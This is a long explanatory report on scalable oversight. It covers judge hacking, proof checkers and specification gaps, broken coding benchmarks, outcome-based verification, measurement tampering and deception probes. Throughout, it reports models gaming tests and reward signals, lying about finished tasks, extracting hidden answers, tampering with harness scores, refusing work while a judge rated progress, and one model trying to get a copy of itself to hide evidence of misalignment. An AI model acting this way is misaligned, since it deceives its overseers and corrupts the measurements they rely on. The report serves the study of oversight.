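This is a problem for testing debate on tasks without known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge on such tasks and measuring progress with a more powerful one. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a similar setup without a debating opponent, and the more powerful judge's scores showed excellent progress even though the model was refusing to do the work.

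A judge's performance on a fixed test also poorly predicted how well it would work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet training with the larger judge produced much worse models, as scored by gpt-oss-120b. The fixed test contained ordinary answers, while training produced answers that were new to both judges.

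### The judge's own quality or its lead

Kenton's model hacked a weakened judge faster, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' models took longer to hack larger judges that scored immediately. These results could mean that how easily a model fools a judge depends on the judge's quality, or on how much more capable the judge is than the model being trained. Replacing the judge while keeping the model fixed changes both, so neither experiment can separate their effects.

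In October 2026, Wang paired two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with a range of judges. Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang measured the depth of hacking by the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. For example, the smaller model raised the share of wrong answers accepted by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 16 to 47 per cent, which is 31 of a possible 84 points, or a depth of 0.37.

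Across the 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's quality (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14), so models tended to fool better judges less thoroughly. Its correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, with an interval that included zero (−0.80 to 0.34). This favours quality as the explanation, but the difference between the two correlations was too uncertain to rule out the lead. The intervals are also too narrow, because the pairings shared models and judges.

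A comparison that Wang planned in advance is evidence against the idea that the judge's lead over the model explains how fast hacking happens. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If a larger lead gave more protection, hacking should have taken at least as long in the first pairing, but it reached the chosen threshold 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison also gave evidence against this explanation.

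A judge's size only roughly predicted its quality. Within a family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, but among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, the depth of hacking ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. A developer who chose the largest judge available could end up with a worse one than a developer who compared several of the same size.

Wang also checked whether the judges were responsible for the models' lack of progress at maths. Rewarding the larger model for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, whereas rewarding it for a judge's approval produced no detectable gain. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward, so the judges may not have caused its lack of progress.

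These results come from a single author who used very small models and no debate opponent. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model being trained. In the other pairing, the judge was smaller than the model but about equally good at the problems. The model fooled both this judge and the comparison judge almost completely, which left little room to detect a difference between them. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that are much more capable than their judges, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

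If the judge's own quality matters most, developers could spend heavily on a good judge, test it thoroughly and use it to train several generations of models. If its lead over the models it supervises matters most, the same judge will become easier to fool with each generation, and developers will have to keep improving it at least as fast as the models.

Wells and colleagues now think that AI companies may want to use their most capable models as judges, which would remove the gap. The companies would then have to trust those models, and people could check the verdicts only on questions they can settle themselves.

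If Kenton and colleagues are right that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, then the judge's quality and lead only affect how long this takes. Better judges would still be worth having, because a model can learn more before it starts hacking the judge. But developers would also need a continuing defence, such as repeatedly retraining the judge or using a program as the source of reward where one exists, though programs have weaknesses too. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than retraining the judge to keep working as models improve, because the opponent improves along with the model it criticises.

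Under any of these explanations, developers have reason to test a judge by training a model against it. They could take problems with known answers, reward the model only for the judge's approval, and record when approval and accuracy begin to diverge. Judges that look equally good on a fixed set of answers may differ greatly in how much training it takes for this to happen.

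## Outputs that a machine can check

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the model reached its highest accuracy when a program compared its answers with known solutions. Most useful work has no answer key, but a program can still check some of it by verifying a proof or running tests.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that reads a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Suppose two of the rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + next(b) = next(a + b), where next(b) is the number after b. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then goes like this:

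2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

The checker compares each equality with the rules. Any attempted proof that 2 + 2 = 5 must contain at least one step that no rule allows, so the checker rejects it. The checker skips comments in the file, so a better explanation of the proof doesn't change the result.

In Lean, a widely used proof language, the only software that has to be trusted is a small program called the kernel, which checks every finished proof. A person or an AI system can find the proof by any method, including guesswork. If the kernel has no errors and its rules are consistent, no false statement can pass, however capable the prover is.

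A sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, which is a great advantage when a model makes thousands of attempts. Suppose a model fails on 3,600 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each. A careful reader who accepts only 5 per cent of wrong proofs would accept 180 of these, and training on that reader's verdicts would make such proofs more common.

Proof checkers can have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof language. A capable system might find one too, especially if its developers trained it against the checker. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk, because the same bug would have to exist in both.

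Lean also lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in place of its proof, so proofs need a check for these gaps, which a program can do. When OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry".

A test suite gives much weaker evidence, because it only samples a program's behaviour. There are 10 billion possible lists of ten digits, so 1,000 tests of a sorting program cover one in ten million of them. If the program fails on one list in 10,000 and the tests are random, it passes all 1,000 with probability

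(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90.

Random tests find common mistakes but often miss rare ones, and a fault hidden on purpose may affect only a single input. A proof can cover every possible input, provided it proves the right statement.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists of numbers and a proof that it works. Her specification, the formal statement the program must satisfy, requires only that the output be in ascending order. The system writes a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program meets the specification and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

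The engineer could add that the output must be as long as the input. Given 3, 1, 3, the program could then return 0, 0, 0. If she also requires the input and output to contain the same numbers, it could return 1, 1, 3, which has an extra 1 and is missing a 3. She needs to say that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that each number appears exactly as many times in both. For every list x, the program f must satisfy

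ordered(f(x)) and permutation(x, f(x)).

Even this does not cover speed. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would pass, although it might not finish sorting 30 numbers in a human lifetime.

All these programs meet their specifications without doing what the engineers wanted. Anyone can see that sorting 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3, so a single test would have exposed the program that returned an empty list. Before relying on a specification, engineers can therefore check it against worked examples, including examples of wrong outputs it should reject.

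Persuasion matters again when someone has to decide whether the specification is right. The AI system can truthfully tell the engineer that a machine has verified its program for every possible input, and she may not think of the empty list. A more capable system could find stranger programs that meet the specification, and it could give her more convincing reasons to think the specification is complete.

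But the engineer's task is easier than judging the program itself. The full specification has only two conditions. She can write it before the system starts work and show it to a colleague who has not heard the system's explanation.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 shows what a proof checker adds. In February, the company published attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI later said that at least five were probably correct. By then, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts had found an error in another proof that OpenAI had been confident about.

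On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

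OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker automatically rejects a step with the wrong sign.

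Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of results, which have no Lean proof. Coverage in particular fields can also be much lower than the overall 42 per cent. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

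Some manuscripts were also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI-generated junk and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. If a result has a Lean proof, bad writing makes it harder to learn from but no less likely to be true. Without one, mathematicians have to judge the result from the writing, and its clarity or lack of it may lead them to accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one.

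A Lean proof also has to prove the right statement. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This possible mismatch is the mathematical version of the specification gap, and its size varies between results.

One of the most important results is the model's claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the zeta function as defined in Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room to rig the statement, and link to a replication of the check. A mathematician deciding whether to believe the result can concentrate on those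 nine lines.

Other results depend on work that is less certain. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is false, the proof fails even if its own reasoning is correct.

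### When a model writes the specification

Mathematicians often agree on the exact statement of a problem long before anyone solves it. Software developers usually have to write a new specification for each program, and they may want an AI system to write that too.

*VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote a correct program for well over half of them, an adequate specification for slightly more than half, and a valid proof for fewer than one in twenty.

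Models do much better when they receive the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny does much of the proving automatically, which probably explains most of the difference. On a related Dafny task, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

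These results are from 2025, and a model that can produce Lean proofs for research mathematics would probably do much better now. But better proofs don't make the specifications correct. If a model wrote faulty specifications for half its programs and then proved that every program met its specification, half of the proofs would be valid but would establish the wrong property.

*CLEVER* (Thakur et al., 2025), another benchmark in Lean, uses a stricter test. People write a specification and keep it hidden, and the model has to write its own and prove that the two are equivalent. The model cannot persuade anyone to accept a weaker specification. This test is useful for measuring how well models capture people's intentions, but it would save little effort in everyday work because someone would still have to write the hidden specification. A company might reserve it for the few programs where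 a mistake would be very serious.

### Tests that reject good code and tests that accept bad code

Most software has tests but no formal specification. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 examined tests that many developers had used to measure coding ability. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new version passes hidden tests.

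OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, even though three experts had approved each one when OpenAI built the benchmark.

Most of the faulty tests rejected correct work. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

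The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong work, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. If o3 had regularly passed a task with an incomplete fix, OpenAI would have counted the task as solved and left it out.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Engineers then reviewed those tasks, as did AI agents supervised by a researcher. The engineers named weak tests, which can pass an incomplete fix, as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while the AI agents' review put the figure at 4.1 per cent. If the engineers were right, developers who rely on AI agents to vet their tests could miss many of the weak ones.

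Another audit covered the whole benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable because the description was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow.

Even so, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70 per cent, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may have come from incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch, and others from lucky guesses about unstated requirements or from having seen the solution.

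There is direct evidence that models had seen some solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A copied fix may be good code, so copying matters more for measuring a model's ability than for deciding whether to use the code.

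For oversight, a test that accepts wrong work is usually a more serious problem than one that rejects correct work. Rejecting a good patch loses a company time, but accepting a bad one may deploy a security hole. In training, both faults teach the model something undesirable, because overly strict tests reward it for guessing what the test's author had in mind and weak tests reward it for stopping before the work is finished.

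### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers can measure how readily a model exploits tests by giving it tasks that have no honest solution. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from the developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29 per cent of samples.

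The figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. A false report might fool the engineer who reads it, but she can discover that it's false by running the tests. If the model has cheated on the tests, running them may only make her more confident in bad work.

Models probably cheat less often on ordinary tasks, since an honest model can pass those. But Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder, and oversight matters most on hard tasks. Developers can make cheating more difficult by hiding the tests and storing them where the model cannot edit them. This does not help if the tests are weak, because a model can pass weak tests with an incomplete fix, even without seeing them.

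The argument for moving effort away from judges depends on the errors of other methods not growing as systems become more capable. Proof checking meets this condition best, since a false statement stays unprovable however capable the prover is. Tests meet it less well, because a more capable system can find more ways around them, even though it cannot change what they check by arguing.

### Proofs about the physical world

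*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending formal proof from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

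Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to be below one in a million. If a machine can check a proof that the system meets this specification, engineers do not need to understand how the system chooses its doses or believe its explanation of them.

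Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that such proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. Nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a treatment is harmless, and nobody could measure a patient precisely enough to use one. He does not expect advances in AI to remove this obstacle soon. Human society is even harder to model, and nobody knows how to formally define harm for everything a general-purpose assistant might do.

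Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which does not have to be exact. The model can include uncertainty, for example by allowing for a wide range of responses to insulin. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by their co-author Nora Ammann, argues that the aim is not certainty about the world. Engineers already design bridges and aircraft using simplified models with safety margins.

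How much such a proof is worth depends on the quality of the model. If the proof limits the chance of harm to ε whenever the model is accurate enough, and the model is not accurate enough with probability δ, then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred, so a better proof would barely change it. To reduce δ, engineers have to test the model against reality, and someone has to judge whether they have tested it enough. An AI system that wrote the model could try to persuade that person.

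The reply is therefore convincing for narrow systems in settings that engineers understand well, such as a pump or a factory robot. It is much less so for an AI system that gives policy advice or does open-ended research, because nobody has a suitable world model or specification to start from.

ARIA, a British government research agency, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to develop these methods. The fastest visible progress since 2024 has been in finding proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result in its October release took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Cheaper proofs make the verifier easier to build, but they do not show that a world model is accurate. ARIA's plan partly addresses this by monitoring the system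 in use and switching to a simpler, safer controller when events depart from the model's predictions.

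## Verification by outcomes

If engineers cannot prove that an AI system's work will have good effects, they can use outcome-based verification, in which they try the work, or a part of it that is safe to try, and score what happens. For example, they can run the patched web server and count leaks. This exposes the patch to real attackers, who may try things that the tests don't cover and that a judge reading the AI system's explanation didn't consider.

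### Forecasts

Forecasting is the clearest example. Suppose that in September an AI system gives a 70 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by December. In December everyone can see whether it did. The system may have given excellent reasons or none, but its score depends only on the probability it gave and whether the bank cut rates.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy, and lower scores are better. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 per cent forecast of an interest rate cut scores 0.09 if the cut happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the real chance is 70 per cent, forecasters who say so average 0.21 over many such questions, while those who claim to be certain of a cut average 0.30. Overconfidence therefore worsens the average score, even though it might impress a judge.

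*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used outcomes as the training reward. Its models trained on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, forecasting how each would resolve from news articles published before the prediction date. The best version combined seven training runs and had a Brier score of 0.190 on a test set of recent questions, significantly better than much larger models. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

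Questions about past events are a fair test only if the answers have not leaked into the articles or the model's earlier training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses questions about events that have not happened yet. It stores each forecast with the steps that led to it and calculates the reward once the outcome is known.

A single outcome reveals little about the forecaster because, as *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out, a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast may be wrong. Developers can give feedback sooner by rewarding research that meets written criteria, but a person or model has to decide whether it meets them, so the method again depends on a judge. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for too long may drift towards forecasts of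 0 or 100 per cent, probably because they are no longer searching and reasoning properly.

### When an outcome can settle the matter

Forecasts are easy to verify because they usually don't affect the outcome, the result is public, and a wrong forecast does no harm unless someone acts on it. Most work, such as an AI system's redesign of a city's bus timetable, is harder to verify.

The city has to measure what it cares about. It can count passengers, but a crowded bus may mean that people like the service or that they have no other way to get to work. The result also has to arrive in time to be useful. The effects of a new timetable appear within weeks, but those of a new metro line might take ten years, and by then nobody will be using the model that designed it.

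Even a clear improvement may have another cause. More people may take the bus because petrol has become more expensive. The city can deal with this by introducing the new timetable on half its routes, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. It can't do the same for a decision it makes only once, such as where to build an airport.

Finally, the city must be able to survive a bad result. It can restore the old timetable within days, but an AI system that controls the water supply could poison people before anyone has recorded a failure. Officials could reduce the danger by approving each of the system's actions during a trial, but the trial would then show how the system performs with supervision, and the system might perform differently without it.

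### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent causes a serious failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the agent fails at rate p and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs enough trials that an agent failing at that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all:

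(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, calculates that 20 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below 13.9 per cent, and 50 show that it is below 5.8 per cent.

If the agent fails once, the company needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. A good agent can also fail the test through bad luck. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted rate. Such an agent, failing on average once in 20,000 tasks, would complete 30,000 without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. To give it roughly a four in five chance of passing, the company would have to run about 200,000 trials and allow up to 12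 failures.

These figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment or operators. If 30,000 tasks come from 300 customers, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given customer's computers, the company has in effect run 300 trials. If there are no failures, the trials show only that the agent fails for fewer than about 1 per cent of customers.

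The trials also have to resemble deployment, because the patched server could answer 30,000 ordinary requests without a leak and then fail on the first encoded one. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, since an agent that does a million tasks a day would fail at about 100 of them.

### Changing the reading instead of the result

Counting failures works only if the records are accurate. In measurement tampering, an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing ways to detect it.

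In one of the datasets, short programs put a virtual diamond in a vault and then run code written for a robber and a protector. Three readings show the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed contents include a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and print the word "Diamond". All three readings are positive even though the diamond is gone. A fourth reading would help only if the code had not interfered with it too.

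Roger and colleagues tested whether detectors could separate real successes from faked ones without knowing the truth about the complicated cases. The detectors had only the readings and a set of simple cases known to be free of tampering. One method finds cases where the readings disagree, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and trains a probe to recognise similar signs when the readings agree.

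Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On the stories in which an AI system might deceive auditors about its profits, even the best method was far from perfect. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to judge whether programs that passed their tests were correct, the simple baselines beat the new methods. The researchers created the discrepancies themselves, so these results show how well the methods detect known tampering, but not how often AI systems tamper.

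In later experiments, small agents could themselves tamper with their reward signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that agents did so in all 80 training runs that allowed it. In one group of 20 runs, agents solved the task in 1, compared with all 20 when tampering was impossible. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a drop from 20 successful runs to 4.

The drop in solved tasks is stronger evidence than the number of agents that tampered. By the end of training, the agents in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* reset their signal on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing actions at random. An agent that fails at the task also has more time to use the reset by accident. In both studies, the researchers gave the agents a simple way to tamper, whereas a system in ordinary use would usually have to find one.

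*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the software around a language model, including the code that runs, scores and records their work. In the paper's main illustration, most of the edits are harmless, but two lines save a perfect score in place of the measured accuracy. An AI auditor examined published records from five such systems. The share of iterations it flagged for tampering ranged from 18 to 85 per cent across the systems.

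Besides faked scores, these rates include edits that exceeded the agent's permissions or lost track of where a result came from, which Wang and colleagues counted whether or not they improved the agent's score. When the auditor had to find planted tampering by itself, it missed about a quarter of the cases and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the harmless edits planted for comparison. An iteration can contain many edits, so false alarms may have raised the rates considerably.

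Like cheating on tests, tampering with measurements requires no persuasion and probably becomes easier as systems become more capable. Keeping the measuring equipment and its records out of the system's reach is a partial defence, but this is easier when the system writes a bus timetable than when its job includes maintaining the computers that store the records.

### Three scores for one model

Accurate records may still need interpretation. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried in June 2026 to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

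METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
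|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A model's measured success rate depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in three of ten attempts, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those attempts are excluded and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

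All three treatments can mislead. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that were especially informative. Cheating that METR failed to detect would still raise the score under any of these rules.

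METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The model didn't have to persuade METR of anything, but people still had to decide what the scores meant, partly with information from the model's developer.

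### Failures that come too late to learn from

People can learn from the outcome of a mistake only if they survive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that this is the central difficulty with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but a system capable of killing everyone has to be safe the first time. They cannot train it by letting it act, seeing whether it kills its operators and then correcting it. Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear only once systems are very capable. For example, a system might behave well just to deceive the people training it.

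Bowkis and colleagues apply a similar objection to plans for AI systems to do alignment research. Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the system they want to deploy.

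In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical attempt, but thinks researchers can learn a lot before it. They can build small models that show a suspected failure, such as deceiving their developers, and test remedies on them. He also expects developers to keep training systems as capabilities grow gradually, so no safety method has to work across one enormous jump. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike argues that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, and that the first goal is only to align a system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can.

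In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. He would use the results to help automate the more conceptual work safely.

Many intermediate results are easy to check in this way. Researchers can ask an AI system to predict the result of an experiment before they run it, then score the prediction like any other forecast. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research projects completed after the models' training data ends, so that researchers know the answers but the training data doesn't contain them. But they warn that a model trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns only about behaviour in those tests. The model's predictions won't measure honesty reliably unless the tests do.

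Christiano's reply is convincing for research that can fail safely, which probably includes most daily work on alignment. But it does not solve the problem of deciding whether to deploy a much more capable system. Results from weaker systems help with that decision only if the new system resembles them in the ways that matter, and more trials of the weaker systems cannot establish this. Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

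The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol offers some support to both sides. The model's misbehaviour was easy enough to notice, and OpenAI told METR about incidents, including attempts to make another copy of the model hide evidence of misalignment. So at least some warning signs appeared in a model that METR did not think could automate AI research by itself. METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing does not provide.

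## Reading a model's internals and reasoning

A model that hides its misbehaviour well can look exactly like one that behaves well, so good behaviour alone would not reassure METR. Evaluators might still tell the two apart by examining the computation behind the behaviour. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to pick its next word.

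Training may have rewarded an AI model for writing explanations that convince readers. Normally no one reads the model's activations, and developers reward it for its outputs, so training does not directly favor activations that look harmless.

This protection lasts only while developers keep what they find in the activations out of the reward. If they penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by encoding its deception in a form that the probe misses. The probe then has the same weakness as a judge, because the model can learn to fool it.

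### What the model knows and what a person would believe

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it knows, including facts that a human observer would miss. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, receives a video of the room and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries them out.

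Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. Both predicted videos would show a diamond on its pedestal. Extra cameras would make the video harder to fake, but a sophisticated enough plan might fake their footage too.

To predict the fake picture, the predictor had to compute that something would interfere with the camera. In that sense, it has information that the people choosing the plan lack, namely that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

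Training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into terms people use. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports that it is in the robber's bag. A human simulator looks only at the videos and the planned actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that the diamond is on its pedestal.

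In the simple training cases, people reach the right conclusion, so the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every question correctly, and nothing in the data favours the translator. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If tampering fooled people in 2 of 100 training cases, the simulator would agree with all 100 labels and the translator with only 98.

A reporter trained on a judge's answers may learn to reproduce the judge's errors, so access to a model's internals is not enough to avoid them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They do not claim that training would produce the human simulator.

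### Training and using a probe

In practice, researchers often use a probe, which is much simpler than the reporter in the vault example. To build one that detects deception, they might collect 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, and record the activations h at one layer as the model gives each answer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b in the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

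Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. Fitting pushes p towards 1 for deceptive answers and towards 0 for honest ones. If w·h + b is 2, for example, p is 0.88. The researchers choose how high p must be to raise an alarm, test the probe on new answers, and then run it whenever the model is in use. Running the probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes h anyway.

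Researchers can get labelled examples of deception by telling a model to lie, but a probe trained on these may miss a lie the model tells for its own reasons. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add that a probe measures only the concept its makers chose, and may pick up information the model encodes but does not use. A model summarising a novel about a fraudster might trigger a deception probe without deceiving anyone.

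Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million answers:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deceptive answers | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 honest answers | 9,990 | 989,010 |

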